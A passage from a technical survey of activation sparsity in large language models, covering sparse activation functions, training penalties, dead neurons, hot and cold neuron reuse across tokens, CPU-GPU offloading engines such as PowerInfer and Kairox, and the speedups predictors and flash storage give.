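Casting a model of the same size until its loss recovered would take 210 to 385 billion tokens, or 9 × 10²¹ to 16 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed of the ProSparse run, that is 12,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours. In the models that Lomeli and colleagues tested, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took a roughly constant number of tokens per parameter. If that holds for larger models, the operations needed grow with the square of the model's size, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need 100 times as many.

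Few people who run models at home could pay to retrain one, but a developer can do it once and release the result to everyone. The cost is easier to justify for a popular model than for one that has few users or that its developer will soon replace. TEAL's search, by comparison, is quick enough to repeat for each new release.

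## The case for training models to be sparse from the start

A developer who chooses a sparse activation function before pretraining doesn't have to retrain the model later to make it sparse. ReLU takes no more compute than SiLU, so the developer gives up nothing if the finished model is as good as a SwiGLU model would have been. Shazeer's results are compatible with equal quality, as are those of Zhang and colleagues, whose ReGLU and squared ReLU models scored within 0.2 points of SwiGLU in a matched comparison at 1.3 billion parameters. Other experiments have found a wider gap.

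### Functions between SiLU and ReLU

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch several times, each time on 100 billion tokens of web text, changing only the activation function. They treat the candidates as members of one family:

f(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

With β = 1 this is SiLU, with β = 1.7 it is close to GELU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. They added β = 8 as a point between GELU and ReLU. The function equals SiLU(βx)/β, so raising β makes the negative tail shallower and narrower by the same factor. With β = 8, the function's lowest point is −0.035, an eighth as deep as SiLU's.

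| β | Function | x = −0.5 | x = −1 | x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SiLU | −0.189 | −0.269 | −0.072 |
| 1.7 | Close to GELU | −0.150 | −0.154 | −0.004 |
| 8 | – | −0.009 | −0.0003 | about 0 |
| Infinite | ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsity rose as β increased, but the models performed very similarly. At β = 8, many outputs are tiny rather than exactly zero, so that model's sparsity depends on a cutoff or on rounding. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that GELU and SiLU were sometimes slightly ahead, but argue that slightly longer training lets ReLU catch up. They consider the extra training worthwhile because it happens once, while the model needs less computation every time it runs.

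This experiment doesn't quite test the premise, because OPT has no gates. Shazeer had already found that smooth functions do no better than ReLU in ungated layers, and that most of SwiGLU's advantage over plain ReLU comes from the gate. The OPT models therefore show that using ReLU in an ungated layer hardly reduces model quality. To match SwiGLU, a sparse model probably needs a gate or something that works like one.

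### ReGLU with a penalty from the first step

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained new ReGLU models with a variant of ProSparse's penalty in which the weight λ multiplies the average size of the neurons' outputs instead of the sum. The researchers tried eight values of λ, from zero to 0.0001, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, and trained a SwiGLU model of the same size on the same 30 billion tokens.

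| Gate | λ | Active neurons per layer | Sparsity | Loss | Average accuracy, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 0% | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 84% | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 0.00002 | 29 | 99.5% | 2.297 | 46.2% |

In the second model, 911 of 5,632 neurons are active, which leaves 84% inactive. Cetin and colleagues greatly understate this when they describe the model as having "more than 20% sparsity".

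They recommend a penalty of λ = 0.00002. They report essentially no drop in task performance up to 0.00003, but their figures show a drop to 44.8% at that value. At the highest penalty, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average.

The sparsest model in the table is worse than its accuracy suggests. Cetin and colleagues call the rise in loss negligible because it is under 2%, but a rise of 0.042 means 4.3% higher perplexity, about the size of the improvement Shazeer got by moving from plain ReLU to SwiGLU. Compared with the SiLU model, perplexity is 5.9% higher. The accuracy tests are less sensitive, and one of the seven, a commonsense test with five answer options, couldn't show any damage because the models scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

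With the recommended penalty, the pattern held from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The table compares ReGLU models with and without the penalty. The speeds include the effect of new GPU software that takes advantage of zero activations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Inference speed | Energy per token | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
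| 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, although all four have layers of the same width. Within the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. Activity also depended on the token. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "gov", which usually precede something predictable, activated few neurons. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first few tokens of any text.

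### Using the zeros on a GPU

GPUs multiply large matrices in tiles, with a separate group of threads computing each small rectangle of the result. The usual sparse formats collect all of a token's nonzero values in one row, so the groups would have to coordinate before any of them could store its results. Cetin and colleagues avoid this with a format called TwELL, which collects nonzero values only within each tile. In their main set-up, a tile spans 256 neurons and has room for 31 nonzero gates, plus a count.

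The feed-forward layer then needs two GPU programs, or kernels:

1. The first computes the gate values of all neurons. Before writing them to memory, it discards the zeros and records which neurons the remaining values belong to.
2. The second gives each token to a group of 32 threads, which work through that token's list. For each active neuron, they read its up weights, compute the up value, multiply it by the gate, and add the neuron's scaled output weights to the token's result.

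The kernels use no predictor, so the model's output is exact apart from rounding, but the GPU has to compute the whole gate. Unlike PowerInfer, they are suited to processing thousands of tokens at once, when arithmetic limits speed more than memory does. They skip work separately for each token, so they save arithmetic even when every neuron is on for at least one token.

The model with 99.5% sparsity ran only about 18% faster because most of the running time is spent outside the up and output weights, and because GPUs do scattered work much less efficiently than dense multiplication. The largest inference speedup, with stronger penalties, was about 30%. Computation with the up and output weights then took almost no time, so it must account for roughly 23% of the dense model's running time. At the recommended penalty, this computation still took about a third as long as in the dense model,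 although only one neuron in 200 was active.

Sparsity also saves memory during training, because the software has to keep each layer's activations until it computes the gradients, and sparse activations take up less space. The tokens that activate the most neurons often activate more than ten times the average number, which would overflow a fixed amount of space per token. Cetin and colleagues therefore store tokens with up to 128 active neurons in a compact table and the rest in an ordinary dense one. When computing gradients, the kernels again skip the neurons that were off. Peak memory fell by 19% to 28% in the three smaller models. For the largest model, the researchers used the saved memory to process more tokens at a time, which contributed to the 21.9% gain in training speed.

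Those measurements come from H100 data-centre GPUs. Training speedups were higher on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card on which the dense multiplications took about twice as long. Gating also increases the inference speedup. An ungated version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model had similar accuracy but gained only 11% in inference speed, because the kernels can skip most of one of its two weight matrices, compared with two of three in the gated model.

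### Squared ReLU

Squared ReLU is the only sparse activation function that a major developer uses in its current large models. NVIDIA has used it in several generations of Nemotron models. Zhu and colleagues trace the function to *Primer*, a 2021 paper in which So and colleagues ran an automated search for transformer designs that need less compute to train.

It resembles a gated function more than it appears to. If a ReGLU neuron had identical gate and up weights, its output would be

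max(0, uᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) = max(0, uᵢ · x)²

A squared-ReLU neuron multiplies two values, as a gated neuron does, but stores two sets of d weights instead of three, so a layer with the same number of weights can have 50% more neurons. This may be why squared ReLU kept up with the gated designs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when plain ReLU did not. Squaring also shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones, so dropping the weakest does less harm.

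NVIDIA probably chose squared ReLU for quality and simplicity rather than for its zeros. Zhu and colleagues attribute its return to competitive efficiency in language models. Ordinary training software also multiplies by zeros as it does by any other number. If so, Nemotron-H's 93% sparsity is a by-product of that choice.

Meta researchers have tried to use this sparsity to speed up training. NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 can speed up a multiplication if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) forced the activations of a 1-billion-parameter squared-ReLU model into this pattern. The model's final training loss was 2.755, against 2.758 for the dense model. Over 90% of the activations were already zero, so the pattern removed few nonzero values. A stricter pattern that allows much faster multiplication raised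 the loss to 2.789.

The full recipe uses the stricter pattern for activations and the milder one for weights, then returns to dense training for the final steps. With half the steps sparse, the 1-billion-parameter model matched its dense counterpart at 52.7% average accuracy. With 10,000 of 48,000 steps sparse, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.2%, compared with 65.1% for the dense one.

Madhyastha and colleagues estimate from timings of individual multiplications that training was 1.35 and 1.39 times as fast. The second estimate looks too high. If the dense model also trained for 48,000 steps, the 38,000 dense steps alone would limit the speedup to 1.26 times, even if the sparse steps took no time. The experiment also doesn't show whether squared ReLU matches SwiGLU, because it compares sparse training with dense training. The researchers rely on earlier work that found squared ReLU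 comparable in quality to GELU.

### Keeping only the largest activations

A developer can also fix the number of active neurons in advance. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Google's Gemma-2 2B so that only about 8% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are active for any token.

Finding the largest 8% by sorting would be too slow. A standard approximate method made training more than ten times slower. Their replacement, "statistical top-k", assumes that the N inputs to a layer's activation function, p₁ to p_N, follow a bell curve, and calculates the cutoff that about k of them should exceed:

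θ = mean of p + Q(1 − k/N) × standard deviation of p

Here Q(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard bell curve lies. Keeping 8% of neurons means using Q(0.92), which is 1.41, so a neuron is active only if its input is more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average. Each pᵢ then becomes max(0, pᵢ − θ), which is a shifted ReLU whose cutoff changes with each token. Training can undo much of a fixed shift by raising the inputs, but here raising all the inputs raises the cutoff by the same amount. The share of active neurons stayed close to 8% until training ended.

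Each layer also contains its own predictor. The layer splits its input x into a first part x₁ (1,024 numbers) and a second part x₂ (1,280 numbers). With weights aᵢ and bᵢ, a neuron's output is

zᵢ = GELU(max(0, aᵢ · x₁ − θ)) × (bᵢ · x₂)

An engine computes aᵢ · x₁ for all 13,824 neurons, finds the roughly 1,106 that pass the cutoff, and reads bᵢ and the output weights only for those. This cuts the arithmetic in the feed-forward layer by a factor of about 3.5. Because the predictor is part of the layer, it can't miss an active neuron and needs no separate training.

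Chong You and colleagues trained the model on the full Gemma-2 recipe of 2 trillion tokens, far more than any other experiment in this section, and report benchmark results close to Gemma-2's. The model also limits attention to 256 earlier tokens. Together, sparse activations and limited attention made it generate text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a T4, an older data-centre GPU.

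The same researchers also trained simpler alternatives for a sixth of the usual steps. Replacing Gemma-2's GELU with ReLU, or keeping only the largest activations without splitting the input, greatly reduced quality. Squared ReLU saved too little arithmetic, but they used it in a gated layer, which NVIDIA did not. Splitting the input improved both quality and speed, a result they had not expected and don't explain.

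Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones and laptops, uses the same kind of bell-curve cutoff, but only in its first ten feed-forward layers. Its published configuration sets those layers to 95% sparsity and leaves the others dense.

### Switching at random between SiLU and ReLU

In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli and colleagues train with both SiLU and ReLU. When a gate value is negative, the model uses SiLU's output with probability p and zero otherwise. The neuron then has a nonzero slope some of the time, so training can still adjust it, and the rest of the model adapts to zeros. For the last 5% to 10% of training steps, the model uses only ReLU.

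They trained gated models with 1.5 billion parameters on 47 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens. The third row uses p = 0.3 and switches to ReLU for the last 5% of steps.

| Function during training | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B | Average score, 1.5B | Average score, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 | 45.4 | 51.5 |
| ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 | 44.1 | 48.6 |
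| Random, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 | 45.1 | 50.9 |

Random switching closed 59% of the gap in loss between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. Both stages are necessary. A model trained with random switching but without the final stage had a loss of 2.305 when run with ReLU, worse than a model trained with ReLU throughout. Training with SiLU alone and changing to ReLU near the end gave about 80% sparsity, but the model was not competitive.

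In their later paper on model casting, Lomeli and colleagues report that random switching produces more than 90% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the 3-billion-parameter model generated tokens 1.65 times as fast on a single CPU core.

Two further runs tested the halves of SiLU separately. A function that follows SiLU for negative inputs and ReLU for positive ones had losses of 2.124 and 1.980, almost as good as SiLU's. A function that outputs zero for negative inputs and follows SiLU for positive ones had losses of 2.151 and 2.033, much closer to ReLU's. Over 90% of SiLU's advantage in these models came from its nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which also prevent an engine from skipping neurons without changing the result. This makes it less likely that a function can produce zeros throughout training and keep all of SiLU's quality.

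### Dead neurons

SiLU's negative side could help because the model uses the outputs it produces, or because it keeps neurons trainable. A dead ReLU neuron gets no gradient from any token, so it may never become active again. Lomeli and colleagues call this one plausible explanation for ReLU's lower quality, and in December 2026 they still listed permanently dead neurons as a risk of pretraining with ReLU.

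Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it was inactive for all of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. At their recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were dead, and most of these died within the first 1,000 steps. Dead neurons barely inflate the model's sparsity figure, though. If a developer deleted 30% of the neurons, the model would still have 29 active neurons out of about 3,940, or 99.3% sparsity.

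They then tried two remedies. The first gives dead neurons a slightly different set of gate weights after every step:

new gᵢ = 0.9 gᵢ + 0.1 × random noise

The noise has the same spread as the model's initial weights. This remedy almost eliminated dead neurons and left the average number of active neurons at 29. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, but the loss was 2.298, practically the same as the 2.297 without the remedy. The second remedy keeps the penalty at zero for 5,000 steps, then raises it over the next 5,000. It also prevented most neuron deaths, but even with λ at 15 times the recommended value, 108 neurons per layer stayed active, and inference was only 1.9% faster than the dense model's.

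Reviving the dead neurons did not lower the loss in this model, which suggests that they did not cause most of the drop in quality. A layer of this width may have more neurons than it needs, or the penalty may restrict the revived neurons too much for them to help. The unpenalised ReLU models of Lomeli and colleagues may be different, and no one tried the first remedy on them.

### The price in quality

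SiLU fairly consistently outperforms ReLU in gated layers, but the margin varies. Using ReLU instead of SiLU raised perplexity by 1.5% in Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Lomeli and colleagues' models, the increase was 4.0% at 1.5 billion parameters and 7.1% at 3 billion. Luo and colleagues found no consistent winner on benchmarks for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Most of these comparisons used one training run per design, and differences in data and training settings seem to matter as much as the activation function.

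The gap between 4.0% and 7.1% suggests that ReLU might do worse as models grow, though two sizes from one study are not enough to establish a trend. Training length is another concern, because most of the matched models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, far fewer than current models do. The ReLU version of Gemma-2, in which You and colleagues saw a large loss of quality, trained on roughly 330 billion tokens, or about 170 per parameter. Nemotron shows that a sparse function can work in a very large model, but without a SwiGLU model trained on the same data, it is hard to know whether SwiGLU would have done better, or by how much.

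The training speedup from sparsity, which dense SwiGLU models don't get, could make up for some of the loss. A 2-billion-parameter model that trains 22% faster can process 22% more tokens in the same time. Cetin and colleagues compared their models after the same number of tokens, so their comparison doesn't include this gain.

For now, mixing SiLU and ReLU seems better for a new model than using ReLU throughout. Random switching between the two, followed by ReLU, left perplexity 1.6% to 1.8% above SiLU's, close to the 1.5% increase from model casting at 89% sparsity. Developers who plan for either method can make the switch within the original training run, so a sparse model need not cost more to train than a dense one. It would still be slightly worse than a SwiGLU model trained on the same number of tokens.

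## Whether the same neurons stay hot

PowerInfer's fixed split between GPU and CPU works well only if the same neurons stay hot from one text to the next. In ReLU models they largely do, when activity is averaged over long texts. Over a few tokens, however, activity among the cold neurons can rise sharply, and the CPU then has far more to compute than it does on average.

### Across tasks

Song and colleagues measured how often each neuron in the 30th layer of OPT-30B activated on general text and on four question sets covering physical commonsense, school science, common misconceptions and reading comprehension. The most active 20% of neurons overlapped by more than 90% between these texts. Two random sets of that size would share only 20% of their members, so the layer has a hot set that changes little between these tasks. They conclude that the hot set is a property of the model rather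 than of the text. But all four question sets are in English, and none tests programming, so the hot set may be less stable over a wider range of uses.

SwiGLU models seem to have a weaker version of the same pattern. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (*SelectInfer*, 2026) ran Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarisation and translation, and ranked the neurons by the size of their outputs. The top 40% overlapped by 68% to 72% between pairs of tasks, compared with 40% for random sets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, that is about 0.5, compared with almost 0.9 for the OPT-30B layer.

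They also report a cross-task overlap of only 24% to 26% as evidence that each task has its own neurons. This figure is lower than random sets would give, so they probably calculated it differently. If it is a share of all neurons rather than of the top 40%, the overlap is equivalent to 60% to 65%, close to the first result.

### Within one text

Mirzadeh and colleagues define aggregated sparsity as the share of neurons that a model has not used in processing its first t tokens. In OPT-6.7B, about half the neurons were still unused after 150 tokens. If a layer with 97% sparsity picked its active neurons at random for each token, only about 1% (0.97¹⁵⁰) would be unused by then.

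This reuse may occur because some neurons are active in every text, or because neurons that are active for one token stay active for the next few when the subject hasn't changed. An engine with a fixed split benefits only in the first case, while an engine that can change which neurons it keeps in fast memory benefits in the second.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model could work with only recently used neurons. After processing 128 tokens normally, the model alternated between blocks of tokens where it could load new output weights and blocks where it could use only those already loaded. Perplexity rose only slightly, but it rose much more when they chose the available weights at random.

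*LLM in a flash* (2023) uses the same effect to run models from flash storage. It keeps in memory the neurons that the last few tokens used and loads only the missing ones. In OPT-6.7B, a predictor selected about 10% of neurons for each token, but the engine had to load only 2.4%. Keeping the neurons for five tokens took memory equal to 24% of the feed-forward layers. If each token's 10% had been independent of the others, five tokens would have needed 41%, and the engine would have had to load another 5.9% for the next token.

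### Bursts among the cold neurons

Jiang and colleagues measured how the CPU's work varies from token to token under a fixed split. They put the 2,000 hottest of the 16,384 neurons in each layer of OPT-6.7B on the GPU and left the rest to the CPU. In layer 0, the number of active cold neurons jumped from nearly zero to over 3,000 between adjacent tokens. High counts tended to come in runs of consecutive tokens.

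On a PC with a 12 GB RTX 3080 Ti, the time per token ranged from about 50 to nearly 200 milliseconds within a single 256-token answer. Most of the variation came from the CPU's computing time, which ranged from about 30 to nearly 150 milliseconds.

The jump in layer 0 is too small to cause such delays by itself. At the CPU memory speed of PowerInfer's faster test PC, reading the weights of 3,000 of these neurons would take about 0.7 milliseconds. For the CPU's time to vary by more than 100 milliseconds, activity has to rise in many layers at once.

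*Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar instability in LLaMA2-70B. About 52% of the neurons initially classed as hot changed in activity during generation. The paper's system, Hermes, assigns cold neurons to memory modules with small built-in processors. A fixed split was 1.63 times slower than an ideal one that always had the right neurons on the GPU.

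### Why both findings can be true

The cross-task overlap compares averages over long texts, which can be stable even when activity varies greatly between tokens. Suppose 3,000 cold neurons are all active together on one token in 50 and inactive otherwise. Each has an activation frequency of 2%, so they will rank as cold in any long profile, whatever the task. The CPU computes an average of 60 of these neurons per token, but it has to compute all 3,000 on the tokens that activate them.

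If those neurons were active independently, the number active at once would nearly always be between 40 and 80. A jump from almost none to thousands therefore means that many cold neurons respond to the same kinds of token or subject.

The Hermes paper found signs of both a lasting hot set and short-term changes. In LLaMA-13B, the active neurons for adjacent tokens were over 90% similar. Similarity fell to about 70% for tokens more than ten positions apart and hardly changed beyond 25. This decline and levelling off suggest that some neurons follow the immediate context while others are active throughout. The percentages depend on the similarity measure.

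A fixed split is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the GPU can't take over when a group of cold neurons becomes busy.

### How Kairox moves neurons during generation

Jiang and colleagues designed Kairox to move neurons between the CPU and GPU while the model is generating text. Before use, it groups neurons that are often active together, because the link to the GPU transfers groups much faster than single neurons.

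1. **Predict the next layer.** Once the attention part of one layer has finished, a predictor estimates which neurons the following layer will need. The GPU can receive them while the current feed-forward layer and the next attention layer are still running. Like Deja Vu's predictors, this one relies on vectors changing little from one layer to the next. Looking four layers ahead would be much less accurate, since the cosine similarity falls from about 0.98 to 0.65. Layer 0 has no layer before it, so Kairox uses the neurons predicted for the previous token.
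2. **Track sustained activity.** Each group has a momentum score, which the engine updates after every token and uses to decide which groups the GPU should hold.
3. **Adjust the transfers.** The engine checks whether it is waiting for the CPU or for transfers, and moves neurons more or less readily in response.

For a single neuron, the momentum score changes according to

new S = λ × old S + (1 − λ) × A

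where A is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. For a group, A measures how much of the group is active. The engine considers loading a group only if its score is slightly above 1 − λ, the score that a single activation would produce from zero. With λ = 0.5, a neuron that is active once reaches 0.5 and stays on the CPU. If it is active again for the next token, its score rises to 0.75 and it becomes a candidate. The GPU keeps the highest-scoring candidates that fit in its memory, and the CPU computes any other active neurons.

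This filter matters because most cold neurons are active only briefly. In the four models Jiang and colleagues examined, a neuron in the coldest 70% that had been active had less than a 20% chance of being active again three or more tokens later. Loading such neurons wastes time and can push more useful ones off the GPU. In Bamboo-7B, using the momentum score instead of loading the most active groups cut transfer time from 178 to 80 microseconds per layer, while CPU time rose only from 318 to 347 microseconds.

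The third step adjusts λ. If transfers are the bottleneck, the engine raises λ, which gives past activity more weight and slows changes to the set of neurons on the GPU. If the CPU is the bottleneck, the engine lowers λ. In one run of Bamboo-7B, λ settled at around 0.85 in a middle layer and in the last layer, but stayed lower in layer 0, where the engine moved more neurons.

Generating one token at a time, Kairox was 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast as PowerInfer on sparse models, with an average of 2.1 times on the RTX 3080 Ti and 2.4 times on an RTX 4090. Jiang and colleagues moved PowerInfer to the same newer version of llama.cpp that Kairox uses, so the gain doesn't come from newer basic software. They also added Kairox's components to PowerInfer one at a time:

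| Components added to PowerInfer | OPT-13B, RTX 3080 Ti | Falcon-40B (ReLU), RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-layer prediction and overlapping transfers | 1.91× | 1.39× |
| The above, with momentum scores and a fixed λ | 3.23× | 2.88× |
| The above, with λ adjusted during generation | 3.70× | 3.46× |

Choosing neurons by sustained activity contributed the most. Predicting a layer ahead reduced accuracy somewhat. Across five models, average test scores fell by about half a percentage point, and the largest drop on any one test was 3.6 points, for a sparse version of Qwen2 on MMLU.

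Kairox helps much less with models that use SiLU or GELU. Jiang and colleagues tested the original and sparse versions of three models, which gives a fairly direct comparison. The table shows Kairox's speed relative to PowerInfer's.

| Model | Graphics card | Original, with SiLU or GELU | Converted to a ReLU-type function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | RTX 3080 Ti | 1.33× | 1.88× |
| LLaMA2-13B | RTX 3080 Ti | 1.28× | 2.17× |
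| Falcon-40B | RTX 4090 | 1.07× | 3.46× |

When a large share of neurons is active for every token, more of them need space in the same GPU memory, and moving a few hundred barely changes the CPU's work.

### Several tokens at once

Reuse matters more when tokens are processed together, because the engine has to read every neuron that any of them needs. If each token uses an independent 10% of neurons, eight tokens together use 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Real models use fewer, and the difference shows how much the tokens' active neurons overlap.

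Lomeli and colleagues measured whether the same neurons stay hot in a 5.79-billion-parameter model that they had converted with a 90% sparsity target. They compared consecutive tokens from one text with tokens from unrelated prompts. The table shows the share of neurons used by at least one token, which is 100% minus the union sparsity.

| Tokens processed together | Consecutive tokens | Unrelated prompts | Independent tokens (calculated) |
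|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| 4 | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| 8 | 26% | 41% | 48% |
| 16 | 34% | 58% | 68% |
| 32 | 43% | 75% | 86% |

The calculated figure for eight tokens is 48% rather than 57% partly because the model was slightly sparser than its target. With 9% of neurons active per token, the simple formula gives 53%. The rest of the difference probably arises because sparsity varies between layers, and averaging separate calculations for each layer gives a lower figure.

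Unrelated prompts share no subject, so the difference between 48% and 41% mostly reflects neurons that are active unusually often or unusually rarely in any text. The further drop to 26% comes from tokens belonging to the same passage. About two-thirds of the reuse beyond chance, or 15 of 22 percentage points, therefore depends on context. An engine like Kairox can adapt to that part, unlike a fixed hot set. ReLU models such as OPT may have a larger permanent hot set than this model, which Lomeli and colleagues did not profile for hot and cold neurons.

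The model generated the test text itself, sampling tokens with some randomness. When it always picked the most likely token instead, eight consecutive tokens used only 17% of neurons, but most of those texts had become repetitive loops.

Speculative decoding processes consecutive tokens together, so it benefits from this reuse. For OPT-6.7B with 16 drafted tokens, Mirzadeh and colleagues calculated that skipping unused neurons would make the whole process, including drafting, 1.27 times as fast as standard speculative decoding, compared with 1.20 times if the active neurons were random. With 64 tokens, the calculated speedup was 1.14 times with the observed reuse and almost none with random neurons.

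A fixed split performs poorly on this kind of work. When Jiang and colleagues used five drafted tokens on the RTX 3080 Ti, PowerInfer was no faster than llama.cpp for five of seven sparse models, while Kairox was faster for all seven. With ordinary batches, a fixed split's CPU time rose from 103 milliseconds for one sequence to 552 milliseconds for 20 sequences.

The effect of batching also differs between layers. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, found that the early layers of OPT-66B stayed sparse even in large batches, while deeper layers used more and more of their neurons. Each token activated fewer than 1% of the neurons in the early layers. If each token activated exactly 1% of a layer's neurons, a batch of 64 independent tokens would still leave 53% of the layer unused, compared with about 0.1% if each token activated 10%.

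In models without exact zeros, an engine can skip very little once it processes more than a few sequences together. In *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used TEAL to drop about half the input values of each weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, so a single sequence used 51% of those weights. For a batch, the engine must keep every input that any of the sequences uses. If each sequence independently used a random half of the inputs, two sequences together would use 75% of them, four would use 94% and eight would use 99.6%. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) found a similar pattern for neurons in models that run the same layers repeatedly. When each token kept half the neurons, a batch of 16 used at least 99.8% of all the neurons.

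## How much faster a model runs when inactive neurons are skipped

Skipping the 90% of feed-forward neurons that are inactive makes a model run less than ten times as fast, even for a single token, because the engine must first identify the inactive neurons and part of the running time is spent outside the feed-forward layers. The speedup depends as much on the speed of the memory that holds the weights as on the sparsity.

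### The threefold limit

A gated layer has three matrices of equal size, which hold the gate, up and output weights. Without a predictor, an engine has to compute the whole gate to learn where the zeros are. At sparsity s, it can then skip a share s of the other two matrices. If each matrix counts as one unit of work, the dense layer costs 3 and the sparse one costs 1 + 2(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Lomeli and colleagues therefore give the reduction in work as

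r = 3/(3 − 2s)

At 90% sparsity, the reduction r is 2.5. If every neuron were inactive, r would be 3, because the engine would still have to compute the gate, which is one of the layer's three matrices. An ungated layer has only two matrices, and the engine still has to compute one of them in full, so the reduction at sparsity s is 2/(2 − s), which never exceeds 2.

Szatkowski and colleagues note that, with well-optimised software, a feed-forward layer's running time falls roughly in line with its sparsity, so real layers can come close to these figures. The rest of the model runs no faster. If feed-forward layers take a share f of the running time, the whole model speeds up by

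1/(1 − f + f/r)

With f = 70% and r = 2.5, the speedup is 1/(0.3 + 0.28), or about 1.7 times. In the casting experiments, the measured speedup on a CPU was 1.53 times at the same sparsity. Long texts reduce the gain because attention reads stored data about every earlier token, so it takes a larger share of the time. If f fell to 50%, the model would run only 1.4 times as fast.

### What a predictor gains and loses

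A predictor lets the engine skip gate weights too. If running the predictor takes a share c of the dense layer's work and it marks a share m of the neurons as active, the layer's work falls by a factor of 1/(c + m). Zhang and colleagues used predictors about 6% of the size of the layer. The figures in the table are based on c = 0.06, a predictor that makes no mistakes, and feed-forward layers that take 70% of the time.

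| Sparsity | Layer, full gate | Whole model, full gate | Layer, predictor | Whole model, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 70% | 1.9× | 1.5× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 90% | 2.5× | 1.7× | 6.3× | 2.4× |
| 95% | 2.7× | 1.8× | 9.1× | 2.7× |

Real predictors make two kinds of mistake. Marking an inactive neuron as active wastes time, while missing an active one changes the model's output, so designers usually accept more of the first to avoid the second. In the OPT-6.7B experiments in *LLM in a flash*, the predictors missed 5% of the active neurons and wrongly marked 7% of the inactive ones as active. Because so few neurons are active in that model, those wrongly marked neurons tripled the number the engine had to load.

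If the predictor marked three times as many neurons as are active in a 90%-sparse gated layer, it would lose most of its advantage over computing the whole gate. The engine would compute 30% of the neurons, and the reduction would be 1/(0.06 + 0.3), or about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for computing the whole gate. Using both methods recovers much of the loss. If the engine computes the gate only for the marked neurons, then reads the up and output weights only where the gate is not zero, the reduction is about 4.4.

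The missed neurons mostly had outputs near zero, and OPT-6.7B's scores on three tests hardly changed. A ReLU version of Falcon-7B was more sensitive. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending, fell from 54.2% to 50.7% with small predictors and to 53.2% with larger ones. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SparSEEty* that engines that exploit sparsity can also leak information about the text they process.

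### Reading weights from flash storage

Sparsity helps most when the weights are in slow storage, because reading them then takes nearly all of the runtime and f in the formula above is close to 100%. The engine can also keep the predictor and recently used neurons in fast memory, which reduces slow reads more than sparsity alone would.

*LLM in a flash* tested models with only about half the memory they needed, leaving the remaining weights in flash. The table shows how long OPT-6.7B spent reading from flash for each token on an Apple M1 Max laptop as the researchers added techniques one by one.

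| Technique added | Data read | Reading speed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reload the whole model) | 13.4 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Read only predicted neurons | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Keep neurons used by recent tokens | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Store each neuron's weights side by side | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

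Predicting the active neurons cut the data read by a factor of seven but the time by only a third, because flash is much slower at small, scattered reads than at long continuous ones. The method in the last row improves on this by storing each neuron's input and output weights together, so that the engine fetches both in one larger read.

On a machine with an RTX 4090, the total time per token fell from 2,218 to 84 milliseconds, a speedup of 26 times. But the 2,218 milliseconds come from reloading the whole model for every token, which is a weak baseline. Keeping half the model in memory, without using sparsity, would take about 1,110 milliseconds, which reduces the speedup to 13 times. The speedup is smaller on processors that do arithmetic more slowly. On the laptop's CPU, the arithmetic alone took 506 of the 669 milliseconds per token, and the sparse method was about three times as fast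 as keeping half the model in memory, or 1.9 times as fast for the ProSparse version of Llama 2 7B.

### Phones

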